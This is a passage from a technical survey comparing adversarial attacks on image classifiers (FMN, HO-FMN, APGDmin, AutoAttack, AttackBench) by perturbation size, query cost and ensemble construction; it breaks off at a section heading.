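Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used four MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, all but one of which had some form of robust training. FMN ran for 1,000 iterations, and the other attacks had at least 1,000 forward passes. In the main comparison, they ran every attack on every image 10 to 16 times, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation.

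The table gives the median distances on the CIFAR-10 networks. The median is the budget at which the estimated robust accuracy reaches 50%. In each pair, the first figure is the best result from any competing attack and the second is FMN's:

| Norm | Network trained for ℓ∞ | Network trained for ℓ∞ with extra data | Network trained for ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 8 / 8 | 12 / 11 | 13 / 14 |
| ℓ1 | 3.75 / 3.04 | 4.29 / 3.43 | 8.62 / 8.26 |
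| ℓ2 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.032 / 0.032 | 0.041 / 0.040 | 0.024 / 0.024 |

FMN's clearest advantage is in ℓ1, where its median perturbation size is about a fifth lower on the two ℓ∞-trained networks. The competing ℓ1 attacks were FAB and Brendel–Bethge. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the differences are too small to matter for most evaluations.

Few evaluators would tune an attack separately for every image. When Pintor and colleagues used one setting for a whole data set, FMN's lead in ℓ0 became large. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, Brendel–Bethge had to change a median of 28, 44 and 32 values, compared with 11, 17 and 16 for FMN. In ℓ2, DDN still did about as well as FMN.

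FMN was also fast on CIFAR-10, where its untargeted attacks needed 7 to 85 forward passes to get within 10% of the median they reached after 1,000. On two robust MNIST networks, the ℓ1 attack was much slower, needing 363 and 631 forward passes. An evaluator who uses a short run because it was enough for one model may therefore overestimate the robustness of another.

FMN's weakest results were on the same two MNIST networks. On the one trained using provable bounds on its outputs, DDN found a median ℓ2 distance of 0.79, while FMN found 0.94 even with settings tuned for each image. In ℓ∞, Brendel–Bethge did slightly better than FMN on both networks. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images make FMN less effective. Flat regions also make its first estimate of the radius unreliable, because the formula divides by a gradient close to zero.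 FMN can instead start from an image of another class, as Brendel–Bethge does, but the tuned results already include such starts.

FMN performed poorly on the bound-trained network in ℓ2 but well in ℓ0, where it needed a median of 5 changed values, compared with 94 for Brendel–Bethge. An evaluator who knew only the ℓ2 result might have wrongly rejected FMN for ℓ0 as well.

At a budget of 0.5, FMN reduced the robust accuracy of the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network to 65.5%, below the 66.4% from the best earlier evaluation. But FMN's figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of images could explain the difference.

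### FMN against PGD on ImageNet

A fixed-budget attack might be expected to do better at its own budget, because it spends the whole run there. Pintor and colleagues tested this on two ImageNet networks without robust training, ResNet18 and VGG16. Each attack had 1,000 queries per image on 1,000 images, after tuning on 20 others. The success rates were:

| Norm and budget | ResNet18: PGD | ResNet18: FMN | VGG16: PGD | VGG16: FMN |
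|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

FMN always did at least as well as PGD, and its distances also give robust accuracy at every other budget. The test provides little evidence about robust models, because it used undefended networks. These fail under such small changes that the ℓ∞ budget had to be about a fortieth of the usual 4/255 to leave any difference to measure. FMN was also compared with plain PGD, which is weaker than APGD.

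### Tuning FMN for each model

Pintor and colleagues pointed out that FMN could adopt improvements made for PGD, such as momentum and restarts. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *HO-FMN*, took up part of this suggestion. They rebuilt FMN so that the user can exchange three components:

- the loss, which can be the logit difference, cross-entropy or AutoAttack's DLR loss;
- the optimiser, which can be gradient descent with momentum, Adam or AdaMax;
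- the step-size schedule, which can follow a cosine or reduce the step for an image whenever its loss stops improving.

Adam and AdaMax adapt their own steps and don't use a schedule, which leaves 12 combinations instead of 18.

HO-FMN also makes two changes to the attack itself. First, it drops the linear estimate and starts with an unlimited radius, because the estimate would take an extra backward pass whenever the loss isn't the logit difference. In preliminary tests, the estimate sped up the start but barely changed the final result. Second, in ℓ∞ it steps by the signs of the gradient, as PGD does. The original step has a fixed ℓ2 length, so when it is spread over thousands of colour values, each one changes very little. On a CIFAR-10 image, an evenly spread step of ℓ2 length 1 changes each value by about 0.018. Pintor and colleagues had therefore used initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000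 in ℓ∞.

For each combination, HO-FMN searches for the settings, such as step size and momentum, that give the lowest median distance. It tries 32 configurations, running the attack for 200 steps on a batch of 128 images each time. The first eight are spread over the allowed range. Bayesian optimisation chooses the rest. It uses a statistical model to predict the median distance for untried configurations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and picks configurations that look promising or are poorly explored. Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds on the hardware used in the paper, so tuning all 12 would take a little under an hour and would have to be repeated for each new model.

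Mura and colleagues applied this to 12 robust models from RobustBench, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, all under ℓ∞. The top-ranked combination used the DLR loss for all nine CIFAR-10 models. For six of them, it paired that loss with gradient descent and a cosine schedule, which is FMN's original design with a different loss. On ImageNet, the logit difference ranked first for two of the three models.

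Mura and colleagues attribute DLR's success to its insensitivity to the scale of the logits. That explanation seems incomplete, because a step that uses only the signs of the gradient doesn't depend on the scale of the loss either. DLR's denominator also changes the direction of the gradient, which may matter more.

They then ran the three best combinations for each CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 new images. At 8/255, the best of the three gave a robust accuracy 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points lower than FMN with default settings. Some of this difference may come from a weak baseline, since the default run used an initial step size of 1, below the range Pintor and colleagues had tried in ℓ∞.

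Mura and colleagues also compared HO-FMN with APGD, without random starts, and report that it did better on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models. For each model, they compared the best of three HO-FMN runs with the better of two APGD runs. With only the combination that ranked first during tuning, HO-FMN gave a lower robust accuracy than the better APGD run on four models, the same on one and a higher one on four. The largest gap was on the ninth model, at 59.6% against 61.0%. On ImageNet, the top-ranked combination beat both versions of APGD on all three models at 4/255, by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

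A tuned minimum-norm attack can therefore roughly match APGD at the standard ℓ∞ budget and still return the whole robustness curve. The experiments don't show that it matches the full AutoAttack ensemble, or how much tuning would help in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

### APGD as a minimum-norm attack

Mura and colleagues made FMN's components adjustable. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues instead added FMN's moving radius to APGD. Their attack, APGDmin, works in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and can use cross-entropy or DLR loss.

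| Part of the attack | APGD | APGDmin |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | fixed by the user | starts from the linear estimate of the distance, then changes for each image |
| After a success | radius stays the same | radius shrinks towards the smallest successful perturbation |
| After a failure | radius stays the same | radius grows |
| Step size | halves at some checkpoints | halves at some checkpoints and also changes in proportion to the radius |
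| Restart after a halving | from the image with the highest loss | from the best adversarial example |

In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, APGDmin keeps the rest of APGD, including its momentum. As in FMN, the rate at which the radius changes follows a cosine schedule. APGDmin scales the step size with the radius, so if the radius shrinks from 0.50 to 0.475, the step size also falls by 5%. With a fixed step size, each step would cover a larger share of the ball as the radius shrank.

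The restart rule is new because the goal has changed. When the attack is confined to a fixed ball, the image with the highest loss is the most promising place to continue, even if it lies on the edge. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, so a marginal mistake near the original is more useful than a confident one far away.

In ℓ1, APGDmin builds on a separate version of APGD, which has no momentum, changes only some of the colour values at each step, and uses the sparsity of the perturbation to decide when to reduce the step size. It also projects exactly onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the ℓ1 limit and the pixel range. FMN enforces the two limits one after the other, which can leave part of the ℓ1 budget unused. For example, if the ℓ1 projection assigns a change of 0.35 to a colour value that can rise by only 0.1, clipping discards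 the other 0.25, while an exact projection can give it to other values. This may be one reason APGDmin receives three quarters of the queries in the largest ℓ1 ensemble that Scionis and colleagues built.

APGDmin blurs the distinction between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Like APGD, it increases a loss inside a ball at each iteration, and neither of its losses rewards a small perturbation. Only the rule for adjusting the radius makes it a minimum-norm attack. The same is true of DDN and FMN. With a fixed radius, FMN would be a form of PGD that minimises the logit difference.

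The moving radius changes where the attack searches. A fixed-budget run at 8/255 uses all its iterations in the ball of that radius, even for an image whose minimal distance is 2/255. APGDmin would use most of its iterations near 2/255, where they improve the lower part of the curve. If APGDmin cannot break an image at 8/255, it widens the ball and may find an adversarial example at 9/255, which the fixed-budget run could not return.

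### Other minimum-norm attacks from 2025

Some recent minimum-norm attacks don't use a moving radius. *MiniFool* (2025) presents an attack for scientific data in which each input value has a known measurement uncertainty. The attack uses a general-purpose minimiser to find a small squared ℓ2 change that moves the classifier's score towards a chosen target. A scale factor multiplies the uncertainties, and varying it shows how the score for one data point responds to stronger attacks. The minimisation takes more computation than many other attacks, which would add up over a test set of thousands of images.

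*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) tests a method that needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. On 100 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time and found the smallest perturbations among the methods of its type. It always targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. The nearest wrong class is usually closer, so a robustness curve computed from these distances would be too high.

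## What a full curve costs by each route

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve. With a fixed-budget attack, the compute required depends on which budgets the evaluator tries, in what order, and whether a result at one budget can replace a result at another.

### Getting a curve from a fixed-budget attack

The simplest method is a grid, in which the evaluator picks a list of budgets and runs the attack separately at each one. Each run gives one point of the curve. Between neighbouring points, the curve can lie anywhere between their two accuracies. Scionis and colleagues joined the points with straight lines when they reconstructed AutoAttack's curves from ten budgets per model. An evaluator who has only AutoAttack lacks the distances that guided their choice of budgets, and may run it at several budgets where the curve is nearly flat.

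A second method uses the same grid but reuses results from one budget at the next. An adversarial example of size 3/255 is valid at every larger budget, so an evaluator who starts from the smallest budget can drop each image once the attack has broken it. An evaluator who starts from the largest budget can instead drop the images that survive the attack, since an image with no adversarial example within 16/255 has none within 8/255.

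The third method searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image, instead of using a grid. The resulting values can be used like the distances from a minimum-norm attack. Dong, Fu and colleagues describe two such searches in the appendix to their 2020 benchmark. For an iterative attack that is essentially PGD without a random start, they run a binary search on ε, with 20 iterations (40 queries) per value. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks at 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at a similar step size, so some failures after 20 iterations may only mean that the attack stopped too soon.

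For the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε, Dong and colleagues first scan a range of ε values and then refine the result with binary search. They don't explain the scan, but a plausible reason is that a long step can cross a thin region of wrong labels and land back in the true class, so success at one ε doesn't guarantee success at a larger one. Each extra value needs only a forward pass, because the gradient at the original image doesn't depend on ε and can be reused.

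In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues use a search that needs no preset upper limit on ε. It starts at ε = 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 or 1/255 for ℓ∞. It doubles ε after a failed attack and halves it after a successful one until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then uses the remaining steps for a binary search between them. The search has 2,000 queries for ten steps, so each step gets about 200 queries, or 100 iterations of PGD.

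Suppose an image's minimal ℓ∞ distance is 6.4/255 and the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists within the budget. In units of 1/255, the search fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. It then tries 6, 7, 6.5, 6.25, 6.375 and 6.4375. The attack succeeds at the last value, which is only 0.6% above the true distance. A real attack sometimes misses an adversarial example that exists, and the search can't correct that error later. If the attack fails at 7, for example, the binary search tests only larger budgets from then on.

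Restarts can also use up the queries such a search needs. In one attack library, APGD restarts five times by default at every budget, and Cinà and colleagues found that it ran out of queries before the search reached the smaller budgets.

### What AutoAttack costs at one budget

With the settings that Croce and Hein fixed for AutoAttack's four parts, an image that survives all of them takes about 9,700 queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. APGD needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so 100 iterations on cross-entropy take 200 queries, and the targeted version takes 1,800 for nine classes. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, so 100 iterations for each of nine classes take 2,700 queries. Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes.

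An image that the first attack breaks costs about 200, because AutoAttack doesn't pass it on to the other three. If a share ρ of the images survives and the first attack breaks the rest, the mean cost is

9,700ρ + 200(1 − ρ) = 200 + 9,500ρ.

Scionis and colleagues measured how many queries AutoAttack used on 1,000 images per model. On a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 67.8% at 8/255, it used 6,687 queries per image, and the formula gives 6,641. On a model with a robust accuracy of zero, it used 195, and the formula gives 200. The formula is within 115 queries of all 90 of their measurements, which cover 30 models in three norms. It is slightly too high for several weak ImageNet models, probably because the images they already mislabel need almost no queries.

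The formula underestimates the number of queries when the first attack fails and a later one succeeds. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation of one defence, 89.48% of the CIFAR-10 images survived the first attack and none survived targeted APGD. The formula gives 200 queries per image for that model, but the true figure should lie between about 370 and 1,800, depending on how many target classes the attack needed.

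AutoAttack uses most of its queries on images it can't break, so a better defence takes more queries to test. The measured counts range from 183 to 7,566 queries per image, and an evaluator can't know the number before knowing the robust accuracy.

### Nine points on one curve

In an invented example, a model has a clean accuracy of 90%, and its robust accuracy at nine budgets falls in equal steps from 81% to 9%. We assume that images the model already mislabels need no computation and that whenever AutoAttack succeeds, it does so with its first attack. The table compares the computation required by four ways of finding the nine points with AutoAttack. The middle columns are averages over the correctly classified images, and the last is an average over all images.

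| Method | Runs per image | Failed runs per image | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 9 | 4.5 | 40,100 |
| Smallest budget first, dropping broken images | 5.4 | 4.5 | 39,400 |
| Binary search among the nine budgets | 3.4 | 1.5 | 13,400 |
| Largest budget first, dropping survivors | 5.4 | 0.9 | 8,700 |

Testing budgets from smallest to largest and dropping images once they are broken saves less than 2% of the queries. The dropped images would have needed only 200 queries each, while the unbroken images still go through all four attacks again at every budget.

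If the evaluator starts at the largest budget and works down, each image survives at most once. At the largest budget, 9% of the images survive and take 9,700 queries each. The evaluator counts them as robust at all smaller budgets and attacks only the rest at the next budget, where another 9% survive, and so on. By the end, 81% of the images have survived once, which requires an average of 7,857 queries per test image. Successful attacks add another 810.

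The binary search starts each image at the middle budget, or at the larger of the two middle budgets if the number of budgets is even. It needs the fewest runs but uses about 50% more compute than working downwards. A failed run uses almost 50 times as much compute as a successful one, so the order with the fewest failures uses the least compute. For an attack that always uses all its iterations, failed and successful runs take the same compute, and binary search would use less in total.

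Working downwards also makes a finer grid practical. Using 17 budgets over the same range raises the total from 8,700 to about 9,400 queries, because each new budget mainly adds successful attacks, which take 200 queries each. Independent runs at 17 budgets would take about 76,000 queries.

Searching for a precise ε for each image takes more queries. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) presents AutoAttack curves for ImageNet networks, computed by binary search on each image. If such a search takes ten steps and half of them fail, it uses about 49,500 queries per image. Unlike a test at one budget, the curves revealed that at budgets below 4/255, a network trained at 8/255 was worse than the others, which were trained at 4/255.

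### What a failed attack does to the shortcut

Dropping the survivors is correct if they really have no adversarial example within the larger budget. A failed attack doesn't prove that.

Suppose an image has a minimal distance of 3/255 and the evaluator starts at 16/255. APGD's first step is 32/255 long, and the search may settle at a local maximum of the loss where the image is still classified correctly. At 4/255 its steps would be a quarter as long and would follow a different path, which might well lead to an adversarial example. But the evaluator never runs the attack at 4/255, because an image that survives at 16/255 is counted as robust at every smaller budget. A miss at the largest budget can therefore only overstate the model's robust accuracy, in this case at every budget from 3/255 to 16/255.

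Attacks with a fixed step size are especially prone to this. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack generally needs more iterations when more distortion is allowed, so a run of fixed length is weakest at the largest budget, where the downward method begins. APGD scales its steps with ε, which removes this cause of failure, but it can still get stuck in local maxima.

The binary searches rely on the same assumption, since each failure rules out all smaller values of ε. Independent runs don't rely on it, and they can reveal when the attack missed an adversarial example. If the attack breaks an image at 4/255 but not at 16/255, the second result must be wrong, and the evaluator can correct it without another query.

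A partial safeguard is to run only the first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, at each smaller budget on the images that were dropped after surviving a larger one. In the example this adds about 650 queries per image, bringing the total to 9,300. Any image the attack breaks also counts as broken at all larger budgets. The check would miss images that only the later attacks can break, so it is weak for models on which APGD with cross-entropy does badly.

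### The price of a minimum-norm ensemble

Scionis and colleagues offer ensembles of minimum-norm attacks at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each produces a complete curve, and the number of queries doesn't depend on how robust the model is. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run if the result is inconclusive.

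In the nine-budget example, the ensembles use between a third and a tenth as many queries as independent AutoAttack runs. Their advantage over the downward method is much smaller and disappears at the upper end of their range, since they need 4,000 to 12,000 queries and the downward method needs 8,700. However, the ensembles don't require choosing a grid, and if one attack fails on an image, the others may still find a small perturbation.

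For a single point on the curve, AutoAttack often needs fewer queries. By the formula, it uses fewer than 4,000 whenever robust accuracy is below 40%, and never more than about 9,700.

Such comparisons make sense only if the attacks are about equally strong. On the CIFAR-10 model for which AutoAttack used 6,687 queries, the smallest ensemble gave a robust accuracy of 67.9% at 8/255, against AutoAttack's 67.8%. Over all 30 models in ℓ∞, the ensemble's robust accuracy was never more than 1.5 points above AutoAttack's at the reference budget.

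The advertised compute also leaves out the work of choosing the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues first had to run every attack in the pool on their reference models. In ℓ∞ the pool has four attacks, counting APGDmin's two losses separately. Each attack has one basic run, five restarts and nine targeted runs, and each run uses up to 1,000 queries, so the total can reach 60,000 queries per image. Someone who uses the published ensembles doesn't have to repeat these runs, but choosing a new ensemble from new attacks requires new ones.

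### FAB and PGD in 2020

Croce and Hein's older timings of FAB and PGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images show the same pattern. PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to test five budgets in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. One run of FAB covered all five in 1,209 seconds with 10 restarts and 12,093 seconds with 100.

With equal restarts, FAB is 2.6 times faster than PGD. The first of these figures gives a factor of 26 because PGD had ten times as many restarts. The shorter FAB run is still a reasonable comparison, because ten restarts were enough for FAB to at least match PGD's results. Over the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, FAB's average robust accuracy was within about 0.1 points of PGD's in ℓ∞ and 8.5 points lower in ℓ2.

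PGD averaged 6,380 seconds per budget, about half of what FAB needed with the same number of restarts. PGD was therefore faster for one budget, and the two attacks took about the same time for two. On Restricted ImageNet, with ten restarts for both attacks, PGD took 4,738 seconds for five budgets and FAB took 2,268, so FAB was faster for three or more budgets.

Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could save time by skipping images it had already broken at a smaller budget, but they expect FAB with 10 restarts to remain significantly faster. Even if skipping them had halved PGD's time on CIFAR-10, FAB would have been 13 times faster with 10 restarts, but only about 1.3 times faster with 100. These timings are from 2020 and the hardware of that time, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

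### What query counts leave out

A query can be a forward or a backward pass. For an image that survives AutoAttack, about 7,800 of the 9,700 queries are forward passes, mostly from Square Attack. The minimum-norm ensembles use about equal numbers of each. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, as it can when the software also computes gradients for the model's parameters, the 8,000-query ensemble takes slightly longer than AutoAttack does on a surviving image.

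On ImageNet, the class gradients that the standard form of FAB needs for one 224 × 224 image take up about 0.6 gigabytes of memory (about 150 million numbers in single precision). Memory also limits how many images a graphics card can process at once. Even with a 94-gigabyte card, Scionis and colleagues had to cut the batch for one ImageNet model from 250 images to 100 when they ran AutoAttack.

FAB's projection onto a flat boundary takes about as long as sorting the colour values. Croce and Hein consider this time minor compared with the passes through the network, except for shallow networks. Other steps can add more time. On CIFAR-10, PGD took 70,110 seconds in ℓ1, more than twice its time in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and its more complicated ℓ1 step is a likely reason.

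A search for each image's smallest ε soon needs a different ε for every image in a batch. Among the libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib supports this for fixed-budget attacks. Their timings suggest that this support makes batched searches faster. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, they ran AdvLib's PGD and a very similar attack from the Foolbox library with the same search and about 1,990 queries each. One image at a time, AdvLib's attack took 10.0 seconds and Foolbox's took 10.2. In batches of 128, AdvLib's took 282 seconds and Foolbox's took 692.

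Croce and Hein tried six step sizes for PGD on several models and budgets before their comparison, and the 31,900 seconds don't include that tuning. Minimum-norm attacks can also need tuning that isn't counted in their runtime. The tuning that Mura and colleagues propose for FMN, averaged over a test set of 1,000 images, adds about 1,600 queries per image for each combination of loss, optimiser and schedule tried.

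## Measuring attack strength and combining attacks

Two attacks can use the same number of queries and return very different distances, so an evaluator also needs a measure of attack strength. Papers that introduce attacks rarely provide a fair one. Cinà and colleagues point out that each new attack beats its predecessors in its own paper, where its developers chose the models, metrics and query counts. Developers usually report a success rate at one ε for a fixed-budget attack and a median distance for a minimum-norm attack, and readers can't compare the two directly. AttackBench tests both kinds of attack under the same conditions and scores each attack on its whole robustness curve.

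### Running every attack under the same limit

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, which come from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. Of these, six are for the ℓ0 norm, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞. The benchmark runs them on five CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test images, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images.

AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 iterations of one forward and one backward pass. To enforce this limit without editing the attacks' code, it places a wrapper around the network that counts the passes for each image. Once an attack has used up its queries for an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero for any further input. The attack continues without an error but makes no more progress on that image.

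The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example the attack produces for each image. Many implementations return only the last one, even if an earlier one was closer. The scores therefore measure how well an attack searches. An evaluator who runs the same code without the wrapper may get larger distances.

AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks inside its ten-step search over ε. Almost all attacks use their default settings, so a low score can reflect poor defaults instead of a poor method.

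AttackBench stores the distance each attack found for each image. It identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from the pixel values. Someone can therefore add a new attack to the ranking by running only that attack on the same images.

### The empirical frontier and attack optimality

The true minimal distances are unknown, so AttackBench compares each attack with the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. The curve for these smallest distances is the empirical frontier.

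The score, called attack optimality, compares areas under curves. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, A the area under an attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A\* the area under the frontier over the same range. Then

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) ÷ (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A\*),

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy. The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀, since its curve would stay at clean accuracy throughout. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. (AttackBench's printed formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), which can't be right because it would make the product tiny or zero.)

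The following example has five images and two attacks, with distances in units of 1/255:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, already mislabelled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Clean accuracy (80%) times ε₀ (10) is 8. The area under a curve equals the average distance, with each distance capped at ε₀, because an image at distance 7 counts as robust at every budget below 7. The frontier's area is (0 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 10) ÷ 5 = 4.6. Attack A has an area of 5.0 and an optimality of (8 − 5.0) ÷ (8 − 4.6) = 88%. Attack B has an area of (0 + 3 + 4 + 9 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5.2 and an optimality of 82%.

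Attack B's distance of 12 for the last image does not lower its score, because that image sets ε₀ to 10 and any result of 10 or more, even a complete failure, counts as 10. One very robust image can also raise every score. If both attacks had found a distance of 30 for the last image, ε₀ would be 30 and their scores would be 97% and 96%, although their errors on the other images would be unchanged. Two attacks can therefore both score close to 100% and still differ noticeably at the budgets an evaluator cares about.

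The scores also depend on which other attacks are in the pool. If a third attack found a distance of 5 for image 4, the frontier's area would fall to 4.2 and attack A's score would drop from 88% to 79%. In ℓ0, AttackBench's pool has only six implementations, so a strong attack can largely define the frontier it is compared with.

To get a score for several models, AttackBench averages an attack's optimality over them, giving each model equal weight.

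### The leaders in each norm

The table gives the two highest average scores that Cinà and colleagues report in each norm, counting only the best implementation of each attack:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
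| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

In ℓ∞, a fixed-budget attack performs best on both data sets when combined with a search over ε. On CIFAR-10, the four best ℓ∞ attacks are all of this type, and the best minimum-norm attack, PDPGD, scores 90.8%. An evaluator who wants an ℓ∞ curve therefore doesn't necessarily need an attack designed to minimise distance.

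Much of that lead comes from two unusual networks. On the network trained with provable bounds, targeted APGD scores 97.6% and FMN 80.0%. On another, whose activation function obscures its gradients, they score 94.7% and 81.1%. The scores are much closer on the adversarially trained network with the most recent defence, at 99.8% and 98.7%. FMN also ran with its default settings, and Mura and colleagues found that tuning them helps considerably in ℓ∞.

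*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the few attacks that consistently do best in its benchmark, but this is true only within particular norms. σ-zero works only in ℓ0 and DDN only in ℓ2, while PDPGD leads in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scores just 39.3% in ℓ0.

Even within one norm, the averages hide large differences between models. The ℓ2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks show this:

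| CIFAR-10 network | DDN | APGD | ALMA | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Trained with provable bounds | 88.7% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 97.9% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| Activation function that obscures gradients | 83.2% | 92.8% | 37.6% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
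| Average | 92.9% | 92.9% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

ALMA beats DDN on the undefended network and on the one trained with augmented data, but three poor results keep it out of the top five. FAB falls behind because of a single network, without which its average would be 94.0%, ahead of APGD's 92.9% and close to DDN's 95.3%. For evaluating an ordinary adversarially trained model, the last row of networks is more informative than the average.

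The scores of attacks that often fail may be unreliable. On the undefended network, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass per image and no backward pass. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images that the network mislabels without an attack. Its optimality should be zero by definition, but the published ℓ2 score is 66.2%, so the calculation must have treated failures differently from the definition. This hardly affects the top-scoring attacks, which succeed on nearly every image.

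Cinà and colleagues looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all of these attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and all of them vary the step size during the run. These are only correlations, because the benchmark compares complete attacks rather than changing one component at a time. Some of the benchmark's developers also created σ-zero and DDN, two of the leading attacks, but the team has published the code and an online leaderboard, so others can check the ranking.

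The strongest attack may be only slightly better than a much faster one. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scores 0.7 points higher than PDPGD but takes about three times as long (1,086 seconds against 339).

### Choosing attacks for an ensemble

No attack in AttackBench reaches 100%, so each one misses some distances that another finds. Running the whole pool would give the frontier, but in ℓ∞ this means running 33 implementations with up to 2,000 queries each, or up to 66,000 queries per image. A good ensemble contains a few attacks that make up for each other's failures. These need not be the highest-ranked attacks, because running the two best gains nothing if they break the same images.

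For fixed-budget attacks, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) had already introduced a way to choose the attacks in an ensemble automatically, called AutoAE, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble. At each step, it considers every candidate attack with every possible number of iterations and adds the combination that breaks the most additional images per iteration. It stops when no combination breaks more images or the iterations run out.

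This method of choosing the best next step is called greedy, and it can miss the best ensemble because two attacks might work better together than the ones it picked earlier. But adding an attack to a larger ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller one, since the larger ensemble may have already broken some of them. Using this property, Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best rate possible with the same number of iterations. If the best ensemble could break 60% of the images, AutoAE would be guaranteed to break only 38%. The guarantee also holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble.

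In practice, AutoAE did much better than this. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble on a single CIFAR-10 network for ℓ∞ and another for ℓ2, then ran them on 45 RobustBench defences. On 44 of the defences, the robust accuracy was as low as or lower than with existing ensembles, and on 29 it was lower than any previously known.

Scionis and colleagues adapt the greedy method to whole curves in their 2026 paper. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks: σ-zero, PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN and their own APGDmin. They first run the whole pool, including restarts and targeted runs, on 17 models, and every ten queries they record the best distance found so far. They can then compute the curve of any combination from these records without running the attacks again.

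The ensemble starts empty. At each step, the method considers giving any run more queries, up to 1,000 in steps of 100, and calculates

gain = (increase in average optimality) ÷ (number of added queries).

It then makes the change with the largest gain per query. Suppose an ensemble has an optimality of 98.0%. Extending one run from 400 to 600 queries would raise this to 98.2%, or 0.1 points per 100 queries. Adding a 300-query restart of another attack would raise it to 98.6%, or 0.2 points per 100 queries, so the method adds the restart. The method can give queries to a restart only if it also gives queries to the attack's basic run, and it can't give a run aimed at a less likely class more queries than one aimed at a more likely class.

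The method only adds queries, so stopping it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries gives three nested ensembles. Scionis and colleagues call the method a heuristic and give no guarantee like AutoAE's. When the score is optimality, an attack still adds less to a larger ensemble, because only the smallest distance for each image counts. But AutoAE's proof doesn't cover the two extra rules or runs that continue instead of restarting.

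The ensembles of 12,000 queries divide them as follows, counting restarts and targeted runs with the attack they belong to:

| Norm | Queries per image |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGDmin 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

DDN receives no queries, although it leads AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking. One likely reason is that most of the 17 models are adversarially trained, and ALMA beat DDN on AttackBench's adversarially trained network with augmented data. DDN also has no random restarts in this pool, so it has fewer ways to find new adversarial examples. FMN does contribute in ℓ0 and ℓ1, where a few hundred queries improve on some of the distances that the main attacks find.

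### The ensembles against AutoAttack

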